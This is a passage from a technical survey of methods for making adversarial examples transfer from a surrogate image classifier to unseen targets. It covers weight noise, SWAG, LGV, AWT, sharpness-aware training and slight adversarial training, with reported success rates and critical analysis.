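$$\theta = \theta_{\text{SWA}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}\, z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\, D\, z_2$$

where the columns of $D$ are the deviations $d_k$. As with weight noise, each draw needs new batch normalisation averages.

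### Fine-tuning the centre of the Gaussian

Most of the networks around a trained solution are slightly worse classifiers than the solution itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, therefore fine-tune the network so that its neighbours also classify well. They assume a Gaussian posterior $\mathcal{N}(\hat w, \sigma^2 I)$ and move its centre $\hat w$ to lower the average loss over $M$ random draws:

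$$\min_{\hat w}\; \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L(x_i, y_i;\, \hat w + \Delta w_j), \qquad \Delta w_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This "posterior" is an assumption about where target weights might lie. Li and colleagues choose equal variance in all directions because the distribution of targets is nearly impossible to estimate.

Each update of this objective needs a gradient for every draw. To save computation, they replace the average with the worst case in a region where the Gaussian density is high. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the region is a ball of some radius $\lambda$:

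$$\min_{\hat w}\; \max_{\|\Delta w\|_2 \le \lambda}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i;\, \hat w + \Delta w)$$

If the loss is roughly a straight-line function inside the ball, the worst change is a step of length $\lambda$ along the gradient. Writing $g(w)$ for the gradient of the average loss at $w$,

$$\Delta w^* = \lambda\, \frac{g(\hat w)}{\|g(\hat w)\|_2}$$

The fine-tuning gradient should also take into account how $g$ changes between the centre and this worst point. That would require second derivatives, so they estimate the change from a second gradient a short way along the step:

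$$g(\hat w) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(g(\hat w + \gamma\,\Delta w^*) - g(\hat w)\Big)$$

They set $\gamma$ so that the second gradient is always computed 0.1 away from the centre. On ImageNet, where $\lambda = 1$, the update direction is ten times the second gradient minus nine times the first. The procedure therefore favours flat regions of the loss, which may in itself make the surrogate better. Each update needs two gradients, so ten epochs of fine-tuning take about as much computation as twenty ordinary epochs.

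The worst-case ball contains practically none of the networks that the attack draws. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so a draw with $\sigma = 0.009$ lies about 30 from the centre, but the ball's radius $\lambda$ was only 2 in the CIFAR-10 experiment with that $\sigma$. A short step in the worst direction can still do more damage than a long step in a random one, and the fine-tuning did help the random draws. With $\sigma = 0.009$, the worst of 100 draws classified 90.59% of the test pictures correctly before fine-tuning and 91.91% afterwards. The centre's accuracy also rose, from 91.68% to 92.65%.

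Li and colleagues also combined fine-tuning with SWAG, fitting the Gaussian to the weights visited during fine-tuning and adding a little uniform noise. They used a ResNet-18 surrogate to attack CIFAR-10 targets with a budget of 4/255, and a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack ImageNet targets with a budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 column shows the average over six targets with other architectures.

| Surrogate, attacked with I-FGSM | CIFAR-10 average | ImageNet: VGG-19 | ImageNet: Inception v3 |
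|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 43.1% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| With weight noise | 57.4% | 66.7% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with weight noise | 79.0% | 93.5% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned, with SWAG added | 83.4% | 97.7% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning gave the largest improvement on CIFAR-10. The last row is harder to interpret because other settings changed along with SWAG. The learning rate was 0.001 for fine-tuning without SWAG and 0.05 with it, and on CIFAR-10 $\lambda$ fell from 2 to 0.2. The higher learning rate alone might explain part of the gain, since it lets the weights move further.

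### How much noise, and how much SWAG?

As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, an attack with weight noise becomes an ordinary attack on one network. Without fine-tuning, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was highest at $\sigma = 0.012$, 14.3 points above that of the ordinary attack. Li and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.009$ for the fine-tuned network and only 0.002 with SWAG, because SWAG's covariance already supplies most of the variation.

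SWAG's covariance also needs to be scaled. The spread of the snapshots depends on the learning rate, as in Mandt and colleagues' single-weight formula, so it does not directly measure how uncertain the weights are. Li and colleagues multiplied the covariance by 1.5 on ImageNet. With fine-tuning and SWAG, the CIFAR-10 average exceeded the best result with uniform noise. As with the noise, raising the radius $\lambda$ from zero improved transfer on ImageNet, but too large a value made the success rate fall sharply.

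They found little difference between the full SWAG covariance and its diagonal, and used only the diagonal in their experiments. This suggests that the correlations between weights add little useful information beyond how much each weight can vary.

### Comparisons with other surrogates

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 91.3% against ten targets whose architectures differed from the surrogate's. An ordinary attack on the same ResNet-50 surrogate reached 27.7%, the best method that did not change the weights reached 62.9%, and LGV, a fine-tuning method from the same paper as the noise experiments, reached 72.3%.

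They also compared the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with SWAG to ensembles of a ResNet-50, an Inception v3, a MobileNet and an MNASNet. Averaged over seven targets, it reached 92.2%, while the ensemble attack from 2016 reached 46.6% and SVRE reached 57.5%. Fine-tuning one network can evidently help much more than combining a few ordinary ones, even against other convolutional architectures.

The comparison with cSGLD looks just as decisive:

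| Target, budget 4/255 | cSGLD | Fine-tuning with SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 97.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 65.1% | 77.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.5% | 80.3% |
| MNASNet | 51.8% | 82.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.1% | 61.2% |

The first row may overstate fine-tuning's advantage, for two reasons. Li and colleagues copied the cSGLD figures from the earlier paper's 135-epoch run, but the full 225-epoch run reached 90.8% against a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 target may also be too easy for their own method. In their main ImageNet test, even plain I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 every time, which suggests that the target was the same network the attack started from. If that is also true here, 97.1% does not measure transfer to a separately trained network. The other four rows avoid this second problem, and fine-tuning leads by 13 to 30 points in them.

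### Making the picture random as well

Different networks may also process the same picture differently before classifying it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, therefore extended the method with random noise on the picture. At each step, the attack averages the loss over $M$ sets of weights and $S$ noise patterns:

$$\frac{1}{MS}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{S} L(x + \delta + u_k,\, y;\, w_j), \qquad w_j \sim p(w \mid D), \quad u_k \sim p(u)$$

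With $M = S = 5$, every step needs 25 gradients. The fine-tuning searches for the worst small change to each training image as well as the worst change to the weights, which requires a third gradient per update.

The extension used the same perturbation budget, 8/255, but a different set of ten ImageNet targets, including several transformers, so its averages are lower than those above.

| Surrogate | Fine-tuning | Average success rate |
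|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | No | 20.5% |
| Noise on weights and picture | No | 45.1% |
| Noise on weights, fitted Gaussian on the picture | No | 56.4% |
| LGV, five networks per step | Yes | 45.2% |
| The earlier method, random weights only | Yes | 56.1% |
| Random weights and picture | Yes | 75.2% |

The fitted Gaussian in the third row resembles SWAG, but its mean and covariance describe the perturbations the attack passes through rather than the model's weights. It needs no training, yet matched the earlier method with ten epochs of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, where the earlier method already reached 83.4%, the extension added only 2.1 points.

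Li and colleagues also separated the effects of the two fine-tuning terms by setting each radius to zero and retuning the other settings each time.

| Fine-tuning protects against | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither kind of change | 47.7% |
| Changes to the weights, $\lambda = 1$ | 55.6% |
| Changes to the picture, radius 1 | 74.3% |
| Both, at the best pair of radii | 75.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning with neither term accounts for much of the gain over the untuned network, and it did about as well as LGV. The picture term added 26.7 points on its own, while the weight term added 7.9 on its own and only 1.3 on top of the picture term. The picture term resembles a mild form of adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered pictures correctly. The largest gain in the extension therefore comes from making the network slightly robust, and random weights explain only a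 small part of it.

### LGV: collecting weights at a high learning rate

LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity) has a simpler fine-tuning stage. Gubri and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained for 130 epochs and trained it for ten more with ordinary SGD, at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the initial rate of the original run. They saved the weights four times per epoch, which produced a surrogate of 40 networks. As with cSGLD, I-FGSM uses one of them per step.

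The learning rate is the most important setting. Ordinary training ends with a low rate, which lets the weights settle, and LGV's high rate pushes them out again. This makes the networks worse classifiers. The averaged predictions of the 40 networks had an accuracy of 70.8%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. As surrogates, though, they did much better:

| Surrogate, budget 4/255 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
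|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 45.3% | 29.6% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Original network with weight noise | 60.6% | 40.5% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| Original network with three test-time techniques | 80.9% | 66.9% | 56.0% | 23.6% |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9% | 63.9% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| LGV | 95.4% | 85.5% | 67.8% | 25.3% |
| LGV with momentum and input diversity | 96.9% | 89.6% | 82.2% | 45.4% |

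The three test-time techniques in the third row are the skip gradient method, input diversity and momentum. LGV alone beat them on every target, but on Inception v3 the difference was within the variation between runs. Some combinations with LGV did worse than LGV alone. For example, adding the skip gradient method lowered LGV's success rate against the ResNet-50 to 86.9%.

The cSGLD experiments used the same attack and budget as the LGV experiments, so they allow a rough comparison between LGV and deep ensembles. Five independently trained ResNet-50s reached 92.8% and fifteen reached 98.3%, while LGV reached 95.4%. LGV takes 140 epochs, including the original training, whereas five independent networks take 650. The LGV test seems to have been harder, since a single ResNet-50 reached only 45.3% in it, against 57.8% in the cSGLD test. The comparison may therefore understate LGV's advantage.

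SWAG also took ten extra epochs on ImageNet but did worse than cSGLD, perhaps because its lower learning rate barely changed the weights. LGV's result supports this explanation over the idea that low-loss regions are more isolated on ImageNet, because LGV needed only one starting network when it used a high learning rate.

When Gubri and colleagues used each of the 40 networks alone as a surrogate, none was consistently better than the original network, and most were worse. But averaging the 40 networks' weights gave a good single surrogate. The averaged network lies in a much flatter region of the loss than the original. The individual networks also lie in flatter regions than the original, however, so flatness alone can't explain LGV's success.

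### Which directions matter?

The 40 sets of weights differ from their average in at most 39 independent directions, out of 25.6 million. Gubri and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether these particular directions matter or any variation around the average would work as well.

First, they added uniform noise to the average of the LGV weights. This improved the averaged model by 6.9 points across targets and norms, but LGV, whose weights vary in directions found by training, was still 16.1 points better.

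They then drew new networks from the same small set of directions. With $P$ as the matrix of the 40 deviations from the average $w_{\text{SWA}}$, the new networks were

$$w = w_{\text{SWA}} + P z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Apart from its scale, this is SWAG's low-rank part without the diagonal. The success rate was on average only 1.5 points below LGV's, and it was slightly higher than LGV's against a ResNet-50. Most random mixtures of the collected networks' deviations therefore seem to work about as well as the networks themselves.

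This result seems to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that the low-rank part of SWAG's covariance adds little to the diagonal. Both can be true if the variances carry most of the useful information, because uniform noise gives every weight the same variance, while SWAG's diagonal gives each weight its own. Testing this would require drawing networks around the LGV average with only the diagonal covariance.

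The third experiment used principal component analysis to rank the directions by how much the weights varied along them. Gubri and colleagues projected the 40 networks onto the first few directions and added the rest step by step. Against a ResNet-50, the success rate rose almost in proportion to the share of variance included, so the directions with the most movement contributed most. Against Inception v3, each direction contributed about equally, however little the weights had moved along it. DenseNet-201 and VGG-19 were in between. The amount of movement along a direction during training therefore predicts its contribution to the success rate well for networks like the surrogate, but poorly for different architectures.

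Finally, they tested whether the directions are useful around another solution. They ran LGV on a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and added its deviations to the average from the first run. These borrowed deviations beat uniform noise by 8.6 points on average, but were 7.5 points worse than the first run's own. They also worked around an ordinary trained network, if halved:

| Surrogate, budget 4/255 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
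|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network with weight noise | 60.8% | 40.8% | 22.8% | 6.8% |
| Original network with half of another network's LGV deviations | 73.3% | 52.8% | 30.0% | 9.6% |

At full size, the deviations moved the ordinary network out of the region of low loss, and the success rate averaged 32.8 points lower than at half size. The experiment is surprising because two independently trained networks usually don't order their units the same way, so there is no obvious reason why a direction that helps one should help the other. Some of the benefit may come from properties that don't depend on that order, such as how much the weights in each layer typically vary. In principle, an attacker could reuse published deviations on any network with the same architecture and skip the extra training.

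### Changing the weights during the attack

All the methods so far prepare the surrogate before the attack or draw from a fixed distribution. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, instead adjust the weights separately for each picture while the attack is running. At step $t$, their method (AWT) computes the surrogate's loss on the current altered picture $x_t$ and on the original $x$:

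$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWT}}(\theta) = L(x_t, y;\, \theta) + L(x, y;\, \theta)$$

It first moves the weights a little in the direction that raises this loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to lower the loss from the original position:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{AWT}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - r\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{AWT}}(\hat\theta)$$

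with $\beta = 0.005$ and $r = 0.002$. The attack then takes its next step on the new weights. After the last step, the weights return to their original values. The tuning and the attack work against each other, since one lowers the loss on the altered picture and the other raises it. Weaknesses that a tiny change in the weights can repair are no longer useful to the attack, which probably leaves it with weaknesses that more networks share.

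AWT builds on attacks that look for flat regions of the loss around the picture, such as PGN. Chen and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 and ten steps:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | Inception v4 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.4% | 39.1% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| PGN | 80.2% | 82.5% | 73.2% | 49.2% |
| AWT | 84.6% | 86.7% | 77.0% | 59.0% |

With a ResNet-101 surrogate, the improvement over PGN was smaller, at only 0.3 points against Inception v4. Adding AWT to simpler attacks also helped. Against Inception v4, the success rate rose from 39.3% to 58.2% for an attack that averages over rescaled brightness levels, and from 43.3% to 48.5% for input diversity. These results don't show how AWT ranks against LGV or the Bayesian fine-tuning, because the baselines were gradient-based attacks and the perturbation budget was two to four times as large.

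Chen and colleagues justify AWT by treating targets with the same architecture as slightly perturbed versions of the surrogate. They argue that a sufficiently small change in the weights has the same effect as a small change in the picture, so an attack that still works after small changes of either kind should transfer. But a target trained from different random initial weights isn't a small perturbation of the surrogate, so the argument doesn't directly apply to it.

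Their own measurements show the weakness of this approximation. They measured how much the surrogate's output on an altered picture changes under random weight noise, and expected a smaller change to mean better transfer. Over 100 pictures from one attack, the change correlated negatively with success against a VGG-16 (−0.64), as expected. But the measure can be misleading when used to compare attacks. At the lowest noise level on a ResNet-50, the change was smaller for MI-FGSM (0.193) than for PGN (0.224), although PGN transferred far better. Chen and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to drawing too few noisy networks.

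### What each method costs beyond a pretrained model

The following figures are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and count forward and backward passes, of which the original training took 167 million.

| Method | Preparation | Passes to prepare | Gradients per attack step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | New batch normalisation averages for 50 copies | 6.4 million, forward only | 1 |
| LGV | 10 epochs | 12.8 million | 1 |
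| Fine-tuning with SWAG | 10 epochs, two gradients per update | 25.6 million | 1 per network drawn |
| Fine-tuning with random weights and pictures | 10 epochs, three gradients per update | 38.4 million | 25 |
| AWT | None | None | 44, including 4 for the weights |

LGV and both kinds of fine-tuning need a large labelled training set, which an attacker who downloads a network may not have. Weight noise needs images but no labels, and AWT needs only the image being attacked. AWT computes four weight gradients, which adds a tenth to the computation of the attack it builds on. It also needs a separate copy of the weights for each image, which makes it harder to process many images at once.

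The number of pictures also affects which method needs the least computation. To alter 50,000 pictures in 50 steps, LGV needs 2.5 million passes and the version with random weights and pictures needs 62.5 million, more than its fine-tuning took. For a few hundred pictures, preparation accounts for almost all of the computation, so AWT or plain weight noise would save the most.

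## Which ways of training a single surrogate help or hurt?

An attacker who trains only one surrogate has to decide when to stop training, which optimiser to use and whether to alter the training images. The choices that make the surrogate most accurate are often not the ones that make its adversarial examples transfer best.

### Stopping early

*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and, after each epoch, used it to attack nine fully trained targets using I-FGSM with a maximum perturbation of 4/255. The average success rate peaked at 70.5% after 53 epochs and fell to 56.7% by the end, while the surrogate's accuracy on ordinary images kept rising. Stopping at epoch 53 would have produced a better surrogate with about a third of the computation.

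The gain was much smaller on ImageNet. Stopping after 66 of the 90 epochs raised the success rate from 44.5% to 51.5% against another ResNet-50 and from 16.2% to 18.4% against VGG-19. The rate against Swin, a vision transformer, fell from 3.3% to 2.7%.

The older explanation for this effect is based on the difference between robust and non-robust features. A feature is any pattern in a picture that helps to predict the label, and it is robust if it still points to the right label after a small adversarial change. According to several papers from 2021 that Gubri and colleagues review, networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. Non-robust features transfer between networks, but they are brittle. The most useful features for an attacker would be slightly robust, able to withstand tiny perturbations but not one that uses the attacker's whole budget. A network whose training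 stopped early would contain more of these.

Gubri and colleagues tested this explanation by training surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10 from earlier research, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. Transfer from both surrogates peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined, just as it did with the original data. If early stopping worked by favouring robust features, transfer should have declined steadily for the surrogate trained on the robust version and kept improving for the one trained on the non-robust version. They also used a surrogate trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 to attack targets trained on robust or non-robust data, and the same early-stopped surrogate was best against all of them.

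These results are hard to explain as a simple trade-off between robust and non-robust features. But robustness is a matter of degree, and a network trained on non-robust data might still learn the less brittle non-robust features first, in which case early stopping would help there too. The learning-rate experiments are stronger evidence against the older trade-off explanation.

### Why the learning rate matters

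On CIFAR-10, the standard training schedule divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. For each of the nine targets, the best time to stop training the surrogate was between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first drop. On ImageNet, where the rate dropped at epochs 30 and 60, the best epoch to stop for each convolutional target was 31, 35, 62 or 67.

To find out whether the drop in learning rate caused the peak, Gubri and colleagues trained five more surrogates on CIFAR-10, each with a single drop at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked soon after the drop in every run except the one with the drop at epoch 25, when the network was still in its initial phase of rapid learning. With a constant learning rate, the success rate levelled off and never peaked. The name "early stopping" is therefore slightly misleading, because the best time to stop can come after epoch 125 if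 the learning rate drops that late. The older explanation could still be right if networks learn brittle features only at a low learning rate, but the number of epochs would then matter much less than that explanation implies.

Gubri and colleagues measured the sharpness of the training loss, which is how strongly it curves as the weights change, in the most sharply curved direction and summed over all directions. Both measures fell abruptly after each drop in the learning rate, then rose slowly as transfer declined.

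Gubri and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss to a valley. At a high learning rate, each step overshoots the bottom and lands on the opposite slope. Once the rate drops, the steps are small enough to descend into the valley, and the surrogate's adversarial examples soon transfer best. With further training, the weights sink into a narrow hole, where the network's representation of images is too specific to transfer well. Measurements of individual training steps before and after the drop support the first part of this explanation. The narrow hole is an interpretation of the slow rise in sharpness.

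The valley would also explain why most of LGV's networks, which were collected at a high learning rate, were poor surrogates individually, while their average was a good one. Averaging points on opposite slopes gives a point near the bottom.

A drop in the learning rate changes training loss and accuracy as well as sharpness, so the timing alone can't show that flatness improves transfer. Training for flatness directly is a better test.

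### Training for large flat neighbourhoods

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) minimises the worst loss within a radius $\rho$ of the weights, so that the loss is low throughout that neighbourhood. Li and colleagues did much the same when they fine-tuned a trained network, but SAM does it throughout training. Each update needs two gradients, which doubles the computation.

The usual radius is 0.05, and researchers who tune SAM for accuracy rarely go above 0.2. Gubri and colleagues found that larger values were better for transfer on CIFAR-10:

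| Radius $\rho$ | Average success rate, nine targets |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 56.6% |
| 0.05 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 83.1% |
| 0.2 | 81.1% |
| 0.3 | 85.4% |
| 0.4 | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 85.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 64.4% |

They chose $\rho = 0.4$ using separate targets and pictures, and named the method RFN, for "representation from flat neighbourhood". The surrogate classified ordinary pictures less accurately at this radius than at 0.05, so the better transfer did not come from better classification. Transfer also rose or levelled off until the end of training, so the attacker doesn't have to find the right moment to stop training.

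The next table compares the main ways of training a single surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Slight adversarial training (fourth row) teaches the network to withstand very small attacks.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, average | ImageNet: ResNet-50 | ImageNet: VGG-19 | ImageNet: Inception v3 | ImageNet: ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 57% | 44.5% | 16.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Early stopped | 71% | 51.5% | 18.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
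| Average of LGV weights | not tested | 82.5% | 40.9% | 15.1% | 3.1% |
| Slight adversarial training | 64% | 76.3% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 17.4% |
| RFN | 86% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 20.5% | 4.0% |

RFN was best against all nine CIFAR-10 targets and five of the ten ImageNet targets. Slight adversarial training was best against the other five ImageNet targets, including both transformers. Slight adversarial training needed about twice as much training computation as RFN on ImageNet and four times as much on CIFAR-10.

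An RFN surrogate also improved all seven test-time techniques that Gubri and colleagues tried, against every ImageNet target. With input diversity, for example, the success rate against VGG-19 rose from 45.4% to 85.3%. But starting LGV from an RFN surrogate lowered LGV's success rate against three of the ten targets. Against the ResNet-50, it fell from 93.3% to 88.7%. LGV's extra training with ordinary SGD may undo some of SAM's benefit.

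### Flatness and the misalignment hypothesis

"Flat" can refer to the loss as a function of the weights or as a function of the picture. In weight space, sharpness is the largest rise in the training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. In input space, it is the largest rise in the loss on one picture within a distance $r$ of that picture:

$$\text{weight space: } \max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta+v) - L(\theta), \qquad \text{input space: } \max_{\|u\|_2 \le r} \ell(x+u) - \ell(x)$$

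Sharpness is the largest increase in loss within a small radius, measured by changing either the model's weights or its input. Near a minimum, this increase is about half the squared radius times the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. SAM directly reduces sharpness with respect to the weights, while adversarial training reduces it with respect to the input.

The paper that introduced LGV proposed the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis to explain why flatness in weight space helps. An attack moves the picture towards a peak of the surrogate's loss. The target's loss may have a similar peak, slightly shifted. The broader the peak, the less this shift matters.

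A sketch in one dimension makes this concrete. Let $u$ be the position of the picture along a line, and suppose that the two loss curves have the same height $h$ and curvature $k$ but that the target's is shifted by $s$:

$$\ell_s(u) = h - \frac{k}{2}u^2, \qquad \ell_t(u) = h - \frac{k}{2}(u-s)^2$$

The attack stops at the surrogate's peak, $u = 0$, where the target's loss is $h - ks^2/2$. With a height of 4 and a shift of 1, the results for a broad and a narrow peak are:

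| Peak | Curvature $k$ | Surrogate's loss | Target's loss | Target's probability for the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3% |
| Narrow | 7 | 4 | 0.5 | 61% |

Both attacks work equally well on the surrogate, but only the one on the broad peak fools the target.

In the sketch, the loss of attack strength, $ks^2/2$, depends on the curvature of the target's peak, but the attacker controls only the surrogate. If the target's peak stayed narrow, a broader peak at the same place on the surrogate would not help. The hypothesis therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that flat training removes narrow peaks found in only one network and leaves the broad ones that many networks share. The attack would then be more likely to find a shared weakness.

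It is also not obvious why flatness in weight space should broaden peaks in input space. The first layer of a network offers one possible link. It multiplies the picture $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, so changing the picture by $\delta$ changes the result by $W\delta$. The following change to the weights has exactly the same effect on that picture:

$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\, x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

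A network that tolerates such changes to its weights must also tolerate the matching changes to the picture. But the link between the two kinds of tolerance is probably weak under SAM, because this $\Delta W$ matches $\delta$ for only one picture, whereas SAM flattens the average loss over many pictures.

### Why slight robustness helps

Adversarial training replaces each training picture with the worst altered version within a small budget $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$:

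$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}} L\big(f(x_i+\delta;\,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Defenders use it to make networks harder to fool, so it may seem an odd way to train a surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that a very small training budget greatly improved targeted attacks on ImageNet. They took publicly available ResNet-50s that differed in their L2 training budget, and altered 1,000 pictures with an attack budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the target gave the chosen label:

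| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour picture, changes each value by about a fifteenth of one step on the 255-step colour scale. This budget worked best against all the convolutional targets, but a more robust surrogate worked better against the transformers, ViT and CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions).

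The best training budget also depends on which loss the attacker uses. The figures above come from an attack that raises the logit of the chosen label. With the more common cross-entropy loss, the surrogate with a training budget of 1 beat the one with a budget of 0.1 against eight of ten targets.

Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the features that the surrogate shares with its targets. A slightly robust network ignores the most brittle patterns but still uses most of the patterns that ordinary networks rely on. A very robust network ignores many of those patterns too, so an attack on it leaves them intact and the target can still use them. To test this, they altered pictures so that the surrogate's last internal layer represented them as it would represent other pictures. The targets' internal representations changed in a similar way when the surrogate was slightly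 robust, but much less when it was ordinary or very robust.

The results were different for adversarially trained targets, attacked with an L2 budget of 3. Attacks from ordinary surrogates hardly transferred, and success rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust. An attacker therefore needs to know, or guess, whether the target was adversarially trained.

### Smoothness against gradient similarity

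Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall with two quantities. The first is smoothness, which they measure by the curvature of the surrogate's loss $\ell_s$ around ordinary pictures, in the most sharply curved direction. The second is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's:

$$\text{curvature} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 \ell_s(x,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{similarity} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_x \ell_s \cdot \nabla_x \ell_t}{\|\nabla_x \ell_s\|_2\,\|\nabla_x \ell_t\|_2}\right]$$

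A surrogate with lower curvature is smoother, so its gradient changes less as the picture changes. Higher similarity means that the same change to the picture raises the loss of both the surrogate and the target.

It is easy to see why adversarial training makes a network smoother. The adversarial loss is the ordinary loss plus the extra loss that the worst perturbation causes. If the training picture sits at a minimum of the loss, then

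$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{train}}^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2 \ell(x)\big)$$

so training penalises curvature, and doubling the training budget quadruples the penalty. In practice the gradient at a training picture isn't exactly zero, and adversarial training penalises its length as well.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the training budget from zero, the curvature fell steeply at first and then levelled off, because the network was already very smooth. Gradient similarity declined gradually over the whole range. Raising a small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of similarity, but raising an already large one reduces similarity while adding little smoothness. The best training budget varied with the dataset and with the attacker's own budget.

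They also derive a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers. The bound increases with both quantities, but it is probably too loose to guarantee anything in practice. It subtracts a term roughly proportional to $\sqrt{2-2S}$, where $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any picture. This square root exceeds 1 if $S$ is below 0.5, and Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were nearly perpendicular, which means a similarity near zero. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the trade-off than the bound is.

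### Data augmentation and regularisation

Zhang and colleagues suspected that gradient similarity falls because adversarial training changes the training data. A surrogate trained on altered pictures learns from a different distribution than the target did, and its gradients may point in different directions as a result. They tested this with four common kinds of data augmentation, which owners use to improve accuracy:

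- Mixup blends two pictures and their labels.
- Cutmix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels to match.
- Cutout blanks out part of a picture.
- Label smoothing replaces a certain label with one that gives some probability to every class.

They also trained surrogates with SAM and with three penalties, all of which should make the network smoother without changing the data. Input gradient regularisation penalises the length of the loss gradient with respect to the picture, and input Jacobian regularisation penalises the gradients of the logits with respect to the picture. Weight gradient regularisation penalises the loss gradient with respect to the weights.

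Each success rate below is an average over four targets. The attack was PGD, with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 27% |
| Cutout, weak / strong | 53% / 38% | 26% / 23% |
| Mixup, weak / strong | 36% / 19% | 17% / 10% |
| Cutmix, weak / strong | 30% / 13% | 14% / 8% |
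| Label smoothing, weak / strong | 35% / 33% | 11% / 9% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 58% |
| Weight gradient regularisation | 59% | 31% |
| Input gradient regularisation | 60% | 68% |
| Input Jacobian regularisation | 74% | 70% |
| SAM | 76% | 52% |
| SAM with input gradient regularisation | 62% | 78% |
| SAM with input Jacobian regularisation | 81% | 77% |

All four kinds of augmentation lowered the average success rate, some of them severely. Strong cutmix reduced it from 55% to 13% on CIFAR-10. Cutout, the only one that doesn't change the labels, reduced both transfer and gradient similarity the least. Label smoothing made the surrogate smoother on both datasets but still made transfer much worse, so smoothness can't compensate for a large loss of similarity. An attacker who downloads a network would benefit from checking whether its owner trained it with these techniques, since they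 can make an accurate network a very poor surrogate.

All four regularisation methods made the surrogate smoother and improved the average success rate. The two that act on the image reduced curvature in input space far more than those that act on the weights. Flatness in weight space therefore carries over to input space, but Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as marginal and unstable. This counts against explaining SAM's success only by smoother loss surfaces in input space.

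SAM nevertheless transferred better than input Jacobian regularisation in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, but it did worse in every ImageNette test. Zhang and colleagues attribute its strength to gradient similarity, since SAM's gradients agreed well with those of networks trained in other ways. They therefore combined SAM with a penalty on the input. Adding the Jacobian penalty improved on SAM alone on both datasets, but adding the input gradient penalty reduced the CIFAR-10 average from 76% to 62%. That difference almost disappeared at the larger budget of 8/255, so the penalty may have made the surrogate too hard to fool within the smaller budget.

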